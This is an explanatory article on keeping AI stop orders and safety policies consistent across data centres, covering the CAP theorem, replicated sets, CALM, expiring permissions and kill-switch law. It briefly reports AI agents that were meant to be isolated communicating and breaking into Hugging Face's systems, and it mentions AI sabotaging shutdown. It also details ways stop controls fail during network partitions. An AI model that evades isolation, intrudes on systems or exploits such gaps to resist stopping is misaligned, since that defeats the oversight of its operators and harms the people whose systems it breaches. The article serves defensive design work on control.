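# Consistency and availability of replicated safety controls across AI data centres

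## What is replicated, and what a network partition forces

Replicated safety controls are the records that govern whether and how an AI model may run, with a copy in every data centre that runs the model. Companies that serve a model to the public tend to run it in several data centres, because nearby machines answer faster and one power cut should not end the whole service. Each data centre needs current records of, for example, whether somebody has ordered a job to stop. The copies can stay consistent while the network between data centres works. When it fails, each data centre must either act on records that may be out of date or refuse to act until it can check them. A theorem from 2002 shows that no software can remove this choice, although designers have considerable freedom over which records it affects and for how long.

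OpenAI gave a stop order of this general kind in 2026. Right after the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused inference (running a trained model to get output) for frontier models in its research clusters. The pause applied to certain kinds of run, including those that could execute code. Such a pause works only if it reaches every cluster it covers, and the people who ordered it will want confirmation that it did.

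### One service on three sites

Suppose a company serves one model from data centres in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Each is a site, meaning a data centre or cloud region that runs the model and keeps its own copy of the control records. A user's request goes to the nearest site, where a program called an inference engine runs the model and produces its output in small pieces of text called tokens. Each unit of the engine's work is called a job, which may be a single answer or an agent that works for hours.

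The data plane is the machinery that handles requests. The control plane is the set of programs that determine what the engine may do: which models it may load, which accounts it may serve, and which jobs must end. Its central component is the authority, the service that records stop orders and policies and answers queries about whether a job may run. In the example, the authority has one server at each site. Each server holds a copy of the control state, which is all the replicated data that governs whether and how models may run. The control state consists of three kinds of data.

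| Kind of control state | A record in the example |
|---|---|
| Stop order: an instruction that a job, account, model or whole site must cease producing output | Order 4127, confirmed in Virginia at 14:02:10: job 88 must cease output. |
| Safety policy: a rule about what models may do, and for whom | Version 57, in force from 14:00:00: agent jobs may not open connections to outside computers. |
| Usage log: an account of what ran, for whom and under which policy | Singapore, 14:02:07 to 14:02:12: job 88, account 311, 250 tokens, policy version 56. |

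Together, these records show that job 88 in Singapore kept producing tokens for two seconds after Virginia confirmed the stop, and that it was still running under version 56 of the policy two minutes after version 57 took effect. Someone who saw only the stop order and the policy would assume that both had worked.

The kinds also differ a lot in how often they are written and read. An operator might issue a stop order a few times a month, while the engines check for one thousands of times a second. Policies change perhaps weekly. Usage logs grow constantly at every site, but people rarely read them until something goes wrong.

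### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed what is now called the CAP conjecture, that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance (tolerance of network partitions) all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Their proof holds for narrow definitions of these terms, and a lot of later confusion came from reading the terms loosely.

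A network partition is a failure that splits the sites into groups that still work but cannot reach one another. In the example, a fault cuts Singapore off from Virginia and Dublin, which stay connected to each other. Singapore still has power, processors, a copy of the model and local users, so the engine there can physically keep running. Gilbert and Lynch assume that the network can lose any number of messages, and they count even a single lost message as a very short partition.

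In the theorem, consistency means linearizability. The system behaves as if there were one copy of the data, so every read returns the latest completed write. If Virginia confirms order 4127 at 14:02:10, a permission check that starts in Singapore at 14:02:11 must return "no". A check already under way when Virginia confirms the order may return either answer.

Availability has the most misleading name. Engineers usually use it to mean the share of requests that get a good answer in time, measured after the fact. Gilbert and Lynch require that every request to a working server gets a response, even if the network has isolated that server completely, and they set no time limit. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out how far this is from ordinary use. A service that takes a week to respond meets their definition, but a database with an elected leader and excellent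 uptime does not, because a client that cannot reach the leader cannot write, even if it can reach another copy.

The proof needs only two servers, one in Virginia and one in Singapore, and a single value for job 88, initially "run". A stop order is a write that changes the value to "stop". The engine reads the value to check whether the job may run. Assume that some protocol keeps the value linearizable and answers every request, no matter how many messages the network loses.

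1. Cut the network and let an operator in Virginia issue the stop. No message arrives from Singapore, but availability obliges the Virginia server to respond eventually, so it confirms the order. The write is now complete.
2. Take a separate history in which the network is also down but nobody issues a stop. The engine in Singapore sends its question. Availability obliges the Singapore server to respond, and since nobody has written anything, the only correct answer is "yes".
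3. Join the two histories, with the stop in Virginia first and the question in Singapore after its confirmation. The Singapore server receives exactly what it received in step 2: one question, and no message from Virginia. The same program with the same inputs gives the same answer, "yes".
4. In the joined history, though, the stop was complete before the question began, so a linearizable system has to answer "no". The protocol breaks the guarantee that it was supposed to keep, and therefore no such protocol exists.

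A decade later, Gilbert and Lynch gave a shorter version of the argument in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. However long the cut-off server waits, it receives nothing that would show what has happened on the other side of the partition.

The theorem does not determine which operation gives way. For a stop order, it makes far more sense to record the order wherever it arrives and let the query in Singapore either go unanswered or risk a wrong answer. A protocol could instead stay linearizable by never confirming the stop and letting the Singapore copy keep returning "yes". But linearizability also forbids a read of the new value followed by a later read of the old one, so the engines in Virginia would have to keep running job 88 too.

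Clocks are of limited help. Gilbert and Lynch prove a second version of the theorem for networks in which every server has a timer and every message arrives within a known time or never. Suppose the Singapore server sits idle for an hour before the question arrives. It will be in the same state whether Virginia recorded a stop during that hour or nothing happened.

Timers do help when the network is healthy. Without them, a server can't tell a slow message from a lost one, so a protocol that always answers will sometimes give a stale answer even when the network eventually delivers everything. With them, a server can ask a central server and wait for 2*t*<sub>msg</sub> + *t*<sub>local</sub>, where *t*<sub>msg</sub> is the longest a message can take and *t*<sub>local</sub> is the processing time at the far end. If messages take at most 100 milliseconds and processing takes 10, a server that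 has no reply after 210 milliseconds knows that a message was lost, and only then does it answer from its own copy. The internet guarantees no such maximum, as Kleppmann notes, so in practice the timeout is a guess. With a short timeout, the server may treat a slow network as a broken one, while a long timeout keeps the engine waiting.

### A check that gets no answer

The theorem concerns a value in a database, while the company and its users care about a model that produces output. The availability of the value is separate from the availability of the model. Under the theorem, a control server may return no answer, giving up availability to keep consistency. An inference engine does not have that option, because when its timer runs out it either produces the next token or doesn't.

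So every engine needs a rule for silence. To fail closed is to refuse to run the model when its permission cannot be checked. To fail open is to keep running the model in that case. Here is what happens in Singapore after the partition begins and Virginia confirms the stop on job 88:

| Control server in Singapore | Engine's rule for silence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from its own copy | Never comes into play | Job 88 runs on. Stops that arrived before the cut still hold. |
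| Gives no answer | Fail closed | Job 88 halts, and so does every other job at the site that needs a check. |
| Gives no answer | Fail open | Job 88 runs on. A job stopped before the cut can run again if its user resubmits it. |

The fail-open row deserves attention because the database in it is faultless. It never returns a wrong answer, and the stopped job runs anyway, with less protection than a stale copy would have given. A truthful claim that the control database is strongly consistent therefore tells a buyer very little about whether stop orders work. One also has to ask what the engine does when the database is silent. (Mixed rules exist as well. With an expiring permission, a grant that lapses at a set time unless the authority renews it, the engine keeps running until the deadline and halts after it.)

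The outcome in the fail-closed row is easy to misread in reports. Users in Singapore see an outage and the company's uptime figures fall, although the authority worked as designed and nobody ordered most of those jobs to stop. The AI service became unavailable so that the control state could stay consistent.

"Safety" means something different in distributed computing than in AI safety, which concerns the harm that models may do. In distributed computing, as Gilbert and Lynch explain, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, where "bad" means an incorrect result, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Consistency is a safety property and availability is a liveness property, so CAP is one instance of a wider conflict between safety and liveness in unreliable systems. A control server that ignores every request is safe in this technical sense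 because it never gives a wrong answer, but an engine that relies on it and fails open may be doing something dangerous.

"Safety" has a different meaning in distributed computing than in AI safety. In distributed computing, "Job 88 produces no output after the confirmed stop" is a safety property, while "Every stopped job eventually halts" is a liveness property. An AI safety team presumably wants both. The liveness property is weaker than it sounds, because a job that halts after ten years still satisfies it, so operators need a deadline. "Every stopped job halts within sixty seconds" is a safety property, because anyone can see that it has failed if a stopped job is still running after sixty seconds.

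### When the network works

CAP constrains a system only while messages fail to arrive. The database researcher Daniel Abadi argued that systems also trade consistency against latency (the delay before an operation completes), even when there is no partition, and Kleppmann takes up this argument. Abadi called the two trade-offs together PACELC: if there is a Partition, a system chooses between Availability and Consistency; Else, it chooses between Latency and Consistency.

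Distance alone produces the second trade-off. Virginia and Singapore are about 15,500 kilometres apart. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 155 milliseconds, and longer in practice because real cables take less direct routes. If the authority keeps its definitive copy in Virginia, checking it at the start of each request served in Singapore delays the first token by at least that long, which many users would not notice. But that check does not detect a stop order that arrives later, while a long job is running.

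If the engine normally produces fifty tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. Checking before every token and waiting for the answer raises that to 175 milliseconds, and the rate drops below six tokens a second. Checking every hundred tokens reduces the speed by only about 7 percent, but a job can then emit up to a hundred more tokens after a stop. The engine can instead read the copy in Singapore almost instantly, but that copy lags behind Virginia by at least the 78 milliseconds or so that an update takes to travel one way, and by much more if the network is congested.

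A better protocol will not get round this, because the limits are mathematical. Kleppmann collects the known results in terms of *d*, the network delay between copies:

- For linearizable data, reads and writes both take time in proportion to *d*.
- Sequential consistency is weaker: all servers go through the changes in one order, but a read may lag behind real time. Read time and write time must then add up to at least *d*, so |*r*| + |*w*| ≥ *d*, and the designer may put the whole delay on either.
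- Causal consistency is weaker still and only keeps effects from appearing before their causes. Neither reads nor writes have to wait for the network.

Sequential consistency lets a designer set |*r*| = 0 and put the full delay on each stop order, which suits a system where checks vastly outnumber orders. But it doesn't guarantee recency, the property that matters most for a stop. A lag of a fraction of a second is probably tolerable for a chatbot's answer, but perhaps not for an agent that is in the middle of breaking into something. Even then, the lag on a healthy network is small next to the time a human needs to notice the problem and issue the order.

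A partition turns that small lag into a large one. Kleppmann suggests treating a partition as a very long delay. An operation whose duration depends on *d* then takes as long as the interruption, which may be minutes or hours, while one that reads locally stays fast but returns increasingly old data. *Perspectives* likewise notes in passing that a sufficiently late message might as well be lost. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) turns the idea into a theorem, CAL, which replaces partitions with network latency and relates inconsistency, unavailability and latency numerically, with CAP as a special case.

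### What the theorem leaves to the designer

Under CAP, a system can be both consistent and available when there is no partition, but during one it has to give up some consistency or some availability. People often summarise this as "pick two of three", which Kleppmann reports that later debate judged misleading. Designers can't choose whether cables fail, so "partition tolerance" is best read as an assumption that partitions may occur. If a designer assumes they won't, the system's behaviour is undefined when one does.

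Kleppmann goes further and questions how much the proof establishes. The theorem sets no deadline for availability, so a server that waits for the network to be repaired and then answers correctly still counts as available, provided that every partition eventually ends. The contradiction in the proof therefore depends on a partition that never ends. This criticism of the formal statement is fair, but it does little to help a control plane. If an engine needs an answer within a second, any partition longer than a second creates the same dilemma, and the four steps above apply unchanged once availability includes that deadline.

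A related dispute is whether the properties come in degrees. Brewer holds that they do. Kleppmann objects that in the theorem an algorithm either has a property or lacks it, so Brewer's reading is a rule of thumb that nobody can prove. For designing safety controls, the rule of thumb seems more useful than the all-or-nothing definition. Gilbert and Lynch themselves describe systems that accept data an hour old but not a day old, and therefore keep running through short partitions but stop in long ones. A staleness bound is the greatest age at which a site still acts on its copy of the data, and it can change as the system runs. In Gilbert and Lynch's airline example, a reservation system can work from fairly old data while a plane is nearly empty but needs fresher data as the seats fill up.

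A system can also make a guarantee about the period after a partition. Gilbert and Lynch define "Delayed-*t* consistency", under which, once all messages have been getting through for longer than *t*, a read must reflect every write that finished before that period began. With *t* at thirty seconds, Singapore might run job 88 throughout the partition, however long it lasted, but order 4127 would have to take effect there within just over thirty seconds of the network recovering.

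CAP also allows a company to make different choices for different data. Gilbert and Lynch describe an online shop whose cart stays responsive but occasionally loses an update, whose stock figures may be slightly out of date, and whose billing records must be strictly consistent. Control state can be divided in the same way. A site can add entries to its usage log without contacting other sites and send them later, but a stale stop order lets a job run when it should not.

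The division can also separate operations on the same record. During a partition, a site could accept new stop orders from anyone entitled to give them but refuse a restart order (a recorded instruction that lifts one or more named stop orders) until a majority of the authority's servers agrees to it.

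## Stop orders sent to every data centre

A stop order has to work at whichever site receives it, even if that site has lost contact with the others. The obvious design is a broadcast, in which every site obeys a stop order as soon as it receives one and passes it on without waiting for the other sites to agree. Suppose account 311 has agents running at all three sites and an operator near Dublin wants to stop them.

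1. The operator, who must be entitled to give the order, sends it to the authority server in Dublin.
2. That server gives the order an identifier, writes it to disk and adds it to its set of stop orders.
3. The engines in Dublin halt every job of account 311. So far Dublin has contacted nobody.
4. The server sends the order to Virginia and Singapore. Each site adds it to its own set, halts the jobs concerned and forwards the order, so it can reach Singapore through Virginia if the direct link from Dublin is down.
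5. Every few seconds, any two servers that can reach each other swap their complete sets, which makes up for messages that the network lost.

A confirmation after step 3 covers Dublin alone. The identifier also needs some care, because a single running count for all sites would itself require agreement. A site can instead combine its own name with its own counter, as in "Dublin-17", or draw a long random number. (Plain numbers such as 17 stand for identifiers of this kind in the examples below.)

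### Merging copies without a vote

This works without voting because the sites only add to the set. In *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) looked for data structures whose copies can change independently and still end up the same. Engineers call them CRDTs. One of the simplest is the grow-only set, which lets users add and look up elements but not remove them. To merge two copies, a site takes their union. If Virginia holds stops {15, 17} and Singapore holds {15, 16}, both hold {15, 16, 17} after they exchange copies.

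Union gives the same result regardless of the order in which copies arrive (*S* ∪ *T* = *T* ∪ *S*), how they are grouped ((*S* ∪ *T*) ∪ *U* = *S* ∪ (*T* ∪ *U*)) and how often the same copy arrives (*S* ∪ *S* = *S*). The network can therefore delay, reorder or duplicate messages without lasting harm. It can also lose a message, since the next swap includes whatever that message contained.

Shapiro and colleagues prove convergence for a class of data types whose states form a join semilattice, a partial order in which any two states have a least upper bound. Merging two copies must produce their least upper bound, and updates must only move a copy upwards in the order. For the grow-only set, moving upwards means adding elements, and the least upper bound of two sets is their union.

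With majority voting, by contrast, if the Singapore data centre were cut off, it would have only one of the three servers, so it couldn't record anything, even a stop order for a job in its own building.

The proof allows servers to crash and recover, but it assumes that they keep their memory and never send false messages, since a forged order would spread as easily as a genuine one. It also assumes that the copies keep exchanging state over channels that eventually deliver messages. Delivery has no time limit, so convergence is only a liveness property, and the guarantee holds even if stop 17 reaches Singapore a week late.

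### Restarts that name the stops they lift

A set that only grows offers no way to end a stop. Deleting the order doesn't work: if Dublin deletes stop 17 while Singapore still holds it, their next swap puts it back. Shapiro and colleagues get round this with a pair of grow-only sets, one for what users have added and one for what they have removed, which together make a "2P-Set". For stop orders, let *A* hold every stop and *R* the identifier of every stop that a restart order has lifted. Then:

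> Job *j* is stopped if there is some stop *s* in *A* that covers *j* and is not in *R*.

An account stays stopped as long as at least one stop order against it has not been lifted. An identifier that enters *R* never leaves it, so nobody can issue stop 17 again. An operator who wants to stop the account a second time issues a new order with a new identifier. *R* also handles orders that arrive out of sequence. If the restart reaches Virginia before stop 17 does, Virginia records the restart in *R*, and stop 17 has no effect there when it arrives.

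To be safe, a restart order has to name the stops it lifts rather than the account. When an operator in Singapore presses "restart account 311", the software should list in the order exactly the unlifted stops that Singapore holds for that account. The order then cannot lift a stop that Singapore has not received. The same technique appears in the paper as the "observed-remove set", where each addition gets a unique tag and a removal deletes only the tags visible at the copy where the user made it.

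Naming the stop that a restart lifts matters when someone issues a new stop at almost the same time. For example, stop 17 has covered account 311 since 09:00, and every site has received it. At 09:30 somebody in Virginia finds new evidence against the account and issues stop 18. Fifty milliseconds later an operator in Singapore, satisfied that the original problem is fixed, lifts stop 17. Stop 18 needs at least 78 milliseconds to reach Singapore, so this operator cannot have seen it. The table compares named restarts with a simpler design, a single on/off flag for the account, where the latest write wins.

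| Event | With named restarts | With an on/off flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before 09:30 | Every site holds stop 17. Account stopped. | Every site holds "stop". Account stopped. |
| 09:30:00.000, Virginia stops the account | Virginia holds 17 and 18. Stopped there. | Virginia holds "stop", stamped .000. Stopped there. |
| 09:30:00.050, Singapore restarts it | Singapore has lifted 17. Runs there. | Singapore holds "run", stamped .050. Runs there. |
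| Both orders have reached every site | 17 lifted, 18 not. Stopped everywhere. | "Run" has the later stamp. Runs everywhere. |

With named restarts, account 311 runs in Singapore for a few hundredths of a second, long enough to generate a token or two. With the flag, the copies converge on the wrong value, so the account runs at all three sites until somebody notices. This happens even though every clock is correct and every message arrives, and it is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the copies will converge.

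The flag does worse in a long partition. Suppose Virginia writes "stop" at 09:30, and Singapore, already cut off, writes "run" at 11:00. When the network recovers at noon, the later timestamp wins and the account restarts in Virginia, where it had been halted for two and a half hours. Shapiro and colleagues note that a timestamp may be a counter followed by the machine's hardware address. With such timestamps, whether a stop order prevails could depend on which machine has the higher address.

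Counting stops and restarts is another shortcut that can fail. The system adds one for each stop, subtracts one for each restart, and treats the account as stopped while the total is above zero. If operators in Virginia and Dublin both lift stop 17 at the same moment, the total goes from 1 to −1, and the next stop raises it only to 0, so it has no effect. The paper describes this anomaly for sets in general and says it may suit an inventory, where a negative count can stand for goods in transit. In a stop system it would be a serious bug, and testers could easily miss it because it occurs only when two people lift the same stop at once.

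An observed-remove set can still favour the wrong order if the designer chooses the wrong contents for it. When an item is added and removed simultaneously, the addition prevails. If the set lists stops that have not been lifted, a stop overrides a simultaneous restart. If it lists the accounts that may run, the restart overrides the stop. A database vendor's promise of "conflict-free" sets therefore does not specify which order prevails.

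The drawback of this design is that lifted stops stay on file. At five orders a month the file grows by only sixty records a year, which hardly matters, but an automatic monitor that halts thousands of jobs a day would make old records worth deleting. Deletion requires coordination between sites. If Dublin discards stop 17 and its restart while Singapore still holds only the stop, the next swap brings stop 17 back to Dublin without the restart that lifted it. A site should therefore discard the pair only after every site has confirmed that it holds both records. The sites can exchange these confirmations in the background.

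### What a site can conclude on its own

Broadcasting stop orders makes it easy for a data centre to act on a stop that has arrived, but helps much less in deciding that no stop exists. A theorem about distributed programs explains why. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) introduces the theorem with two problems that look nearly identical.

A deadlock occurs when transactions in a database wait for each other in a circle. If the records of which transaction is waiting for which are spread over several machines, the machines can exchange them. Any machine that finds a complete circle can declare a deadlock at once, because no record it receives later can undo the circle.

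Garbage collection means freeing memory that no program can reach any more. A machine's own records may show no path to an object it holds, but there may still be a path through records on other machines. If the machine frees the object and the missing records then arrive, it has destroyed something in use. Before freeing the object, it must confirm that it has received every record, which it can only do by checking with all the other machines.

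A program *P* is monotonic if adding input never removes any of its output, so *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*) whenever *S* ⊆ *T*. The CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity) states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the program's results do not depend on the order in which messages arrive or how they are batched. This is a much weaker requirement than linearizability because it does not guarantee that results are up to date.

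"Somebody has issued a stop on account 311" is like the claim that there is a deadlock, because one order proves it and further orders cannot disprove it. "Nobody has issued a stop on account 311" is like the claim that an object is garbage, since an order still on its way from Virginia would make it false. An engine can halt once it has established the first statement, but it must establish the second to be sure that it may continue.

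Hellerstein and Alvaro summarise a proof by the database theorist Tom Ameloot and colleagues, in which a program needs coordination if it has to send messages however the data are distributed, even when one machine already holds all of them. Singapore might have every stop order ever issued, but it would still have to query Virginia and Dublin to find out whether there were more, and it would need a complete list of the sites to query. If the company opens a fourth site that can issue stops and Singapore's list omits it, Singapore cannot reliably conclude that no stop exists.

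Once operators can lift orders, "account 311 is stopped" may also be out of date, so it is not monotonic either. The history of each order is still monotonic, because it only moves from unknown to issued to lifted. A site that acts on an outdated stop keeps a permitted job idle until the restart arrives, while a site that has missed a stop lets a forbidden job run. Both errors are equivalent under CALM, so preferring the idle job is a judgement about harm, which could be wrong for a model that hospital staff rely on, for example.

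Hellerstein (2026) concedes in *Complete CALM* that the original proof of the CALM theorem covered only queries in Datalog, a logic-based query language, on a particular model of a network, and that people later cited it far more broadly. Stop orders stay fairly close to that original scope, since finding an order that covers a job is an ordinary monotonic query, and confirming that none exists requires set difference, the one non-monotonic operation in relational algebra. The paper extends the theorem to any function between ordered domains and to programs with several permitted outputs, and derives the CAP theorem from it.

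Its main example is an election with three voters, in which two candidates have one vote each and the third ballot is missing. An official can safely announce "no winner yet", because a later result wouldn't contradict that. To announce "no winner" as the final result, the official must first close the polls so that the third ballot can't change it. Similarly, any site in a stop system can safely report "no stop received so far". To report "no stop exists", it must prevent everyone else from issuing a stop for as long as the answer has to hold, and doing that for long would defeat the system's purpose.

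CALM has a known exception. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half fails for machines that work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to each other. The likely reason is that every message must arrive before the round ends, so a machine that receives no message can conclude that none was sent. A partition removes that guarantee of delivery, so the exception does not help a site that has lost contact.

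Broadcasting a stop order therefore cannot stop a job at a site that is cut off. Extra cables, satellite links and faster retries make cut-offs rarer or shorter and are probably worth paying for, but during a cut-off Singapore is still in the same position as the isolated server in the CAP proof.

One response is to let the engine keep running and make amends later. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that finds it has sold an item it doesn't have and sends the customer an apology and a coupon. A company could likewise withdraw an answer that a chatbot gave after a stop order. But an agent may already have sent money or deleted files by then, and the company may have no way to make up for that.

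### What a stop can cover

A stop order must specify a target that the engines can identify. The target can be a job, an account, a model or a site, because each engine has this information about the work it is running.

| Target | What halts | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Job | One answer or one agent's run | The same request, submitted again; other jobs that the agent started |
| Account | All of a customer's jobs, at every site | The same customer under another account |
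| Model | Every job on that model, including future ones | Other models with similar abilities; copies outside the company's control |
| Site | Everything in one data centre | The same work at another site |

A narrow stop order spares unrelated jobs but requires the operator to know which jobs to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, nobody could have listed the jobs to stop, so an operator in that position would have to halt a whole class of runs.

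A stop order sent to every data centre won't halt copies of an AI that run elsewhere and don't receive it, whichever broadcast protocol is used. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. If copies have spread to personal computers, they think that finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

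Sometimes the engines lack the information that an order depends on. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the US government sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Fortune (2026) also reported the shutdown that night.

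The stop applied to all users, although the order covered only some of them. Anthropic said this was to ensure compliance, and Perez explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality. In the terms of the table, the order named a target that no engine could check, and the model was the narrowest available target that was sure to include it. A company can prepare for this only by guessing which attributes a future order might depend on, and collecting customers' nationalities just in case has obvious drawbacks.

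Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing the models' safeguards that had prompted the directive, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. In a broadcast system, a staged return means replacing a broad stop with a narrower one. Suppose stop 40 blocks a model for everyone, and the operator wants to restore access for a list of approved organisations. The operator issues stop 41, which blocks the model for everyone else, and then lifts stop 40. If the order lifting stop 40 reaches Singapore before stop 41 does, the model is briefly open to everybody there.

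Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a remedy for a similar problem in online shopping, where a checkout message can arrive before the last changes to the cart. The customer's browser attaches a manifest, a list of the changes that came before the checkout, and each server waits until it has processed them all. A restart order could also carry a manifest, so that it lifts stop 40 only at sites that already hold stop 41. The sites don't need to vote, and a site that misses stop 41 keeps the broader stop 40 in force.

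### What the law asks of a stop

The legal requirements are much vaguer than the protocols. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provision sets no time limit and doesn't mention systems that are spread over several sites or have lost contact with whoever operates the stop button. Perez points out that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. It's also unclear whether a service running on three sites must halt at all of them.

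In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill has not become law. In a survey dated 4 October 2026, Perez found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no power to halt a running system.

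The bill comes closer to an engineering specification than Article 14 does. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable single capabilities, or shut the model down completely. The duty would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. After certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger. The government would get no switch of its own, so the company's operators would enter a federal order into the control plane as an ordinary stop order.

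The developer would have to act "as soon as practicable" and then confirm that it had carried out the order. Anadolu Agency's account includes no deadline in minutes or hours and no rule for a data centre that the developer cannot reach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. If one site were out of contact and still running the model, whether the developer was violating the order would presumably depend on what "practicable" means and on whether the company could have designed that site to halt by itself.

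The duty to confirm could be the harder one to meet. Confirmations from sites form a grow-only set, so the company can collect them without a vote, provided it has a fixed list of its sites. The set of confirmations stays incomplete during a partition. If Singapore were cut off, an honest company could certify only that Virginia and Dublin had stopped.

Critics doubt that the bill would help at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a cyber intrusion, and that companies might do only the legal minimum. The June directive is some evidence against his point about speed, since Anthropic complied the same night without any kill-switch law. But it fits his worry about unintended effects, since many users whom the order did not cover lost access.

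Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. His proposals include a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where somebody can halt an agentic system. Broadcasting stop orders gives every site that capacity for the orders it has received. If an order can't get through, the site needs a reason to halt that doesn't depend on receiving a message.

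## Permissions to run that expire

If a site may run a job only while it holds an unexpired permission from the authority, losing contact will stop the job once that permission expires. Gray and Cheriton proposed this method in *Leases* (1989) to keep copies of files up to date on a network of workstations.

In their example, a diskless workstation fetches a typesetting program from a file server and receives a 10-second lease on it. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After the lease expires, it has to check with the server before using the copy again. When somebody wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve the change, and each workstation that approves discards its copy. If one doesn't respond, the server waits until its lease expires, then installs the new version.

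A stop order is a change of the same kind. The engine in Singapore holds a copy of the statement "job 88 may run", which a stop order from Virginia would replace with "job 88 must stop". If Singapore is out of contact, Virginia only has to wait for the permission to expire. Virginia can then rely on the engine no longer acting on it, even though no message has passed between them.

Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses. Each entry in the directory also has a lifetime, but its owner may change it at any moment, so copies can be wrong until they expire. Under a lease, the server completes a change only once no valid copy of the old value is left, so every read is correct. A stop system can use both ideas. The authority records the order and refuses renewals immediately, which stops the job early where possible, but it reports "stopped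 everywhere" only after the wait. In CAP terms, Singapore gives up availability when its permission expires, and the stop takes longer to complete.

### The longest a job can run after a stop

Gray and Cheriton don't calculate when output ends, because files have no output under way. But we can derive a bound from their assumption that clocks drift by no more than a known amount. Let a permission last *L* seconds on the engine's clock, counted from when the engine asked for it, and let that clock gain or lose at most *r* seconds per true second. Let a generation, meaning a stretch of output between two checks of the permission, take at most *G* seconds.

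1. Call the moment of the engine's last successful request *a*, and the moment the authority records the stop *s*. The authority says "yes" only before *s*, and the engine has to ask before it gets an answer, so *a* comes before *s*.
2. The engine's clock advances at least 1 − *r* seconds in each true second. It therefore takes at most *L*/(1 − *r*) true seconds to count off *L*.
3. The permission lapses at *a* + *L*/(1 − *r*) at the latest, which is before *s* + *L*/(1 − *r*).
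4. A generation that started just before the permission lapsed may go on for another *G* seconds.

> All output from the job ends within *L*/(1 − *r*) + *G* of the authority recording the stop.

For example, if *L* is 30 seconds, *r* is 200 parts per million and *G* is 5 seconds, then *L*/(1 − *r*) is 30/0.9998, or 30.006 seconds, and output ends within 35.006 seconds. The drift adds only six milliseconds, although a clock with that drift would be off by 17 seconds after a day. For drift to add a whole second, the clock would have to lose about 46 minutes a day.

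Here is the bound at work in Singapore, with an engine that asks for a new permission every ten seconds:

| Time | Singapore | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:01 | Asks about job 88 and may run it until 14:02:31 | Answers "yes" |
| 14:02:05 | Loses contact with the other sites | Loses contact with Singapore |
| 14:02:10 | Runs job 88 | Records a stop on job 88 |
| From 14:02:11 | Asks again every second and gets no reply | Receives nothing |
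| 14:02:31 | Permission lapses, so no new generation starts | Waits |
| 14:02:36 | Last generation has ended by now | Waits |
| Just after 14:02:45 | Produces no output for job 88 | Reports job 88 stopped at every site |

Virginia waits longer than necessary in this case because it allows for a permission granted an instant before the stop. It also allows for its own clock running fast, so it counts 35.013 seconds instead of 35.006. If it recorded when it last granted each engine permission, it could report the job stopped about nine seconds sooner. With expiring permissions, unlike with broadcasts alone, a company can certify that the job in Singapore has stopped even during the partition, provided the engine there follows the rule.

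How long a job can run after a stop depends on when the engine starts counting. Suppose the authority grants permission and records a stop a moment later, but congestion delays the reply by 40 seconds. If the engine counts its 30 seconds from when the reply arrives, the job will run for more than a minute after the stop. If it counts from when it sent the request, the permission will have expired before the reply arrives.

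The "yes" must also come from a server that would know about the stop. If the authority's server in Singapore could grant permissions from its own copy, the engine there would happily renew throughout the partition and never halt. Even on a healthy network, the age of that copy would add to the bound. Either one server must hold the definitive record, or the servers must agree before any of them grants a permission. (Consensus groups use leases of their own to let a leader answer without a vote each time.)

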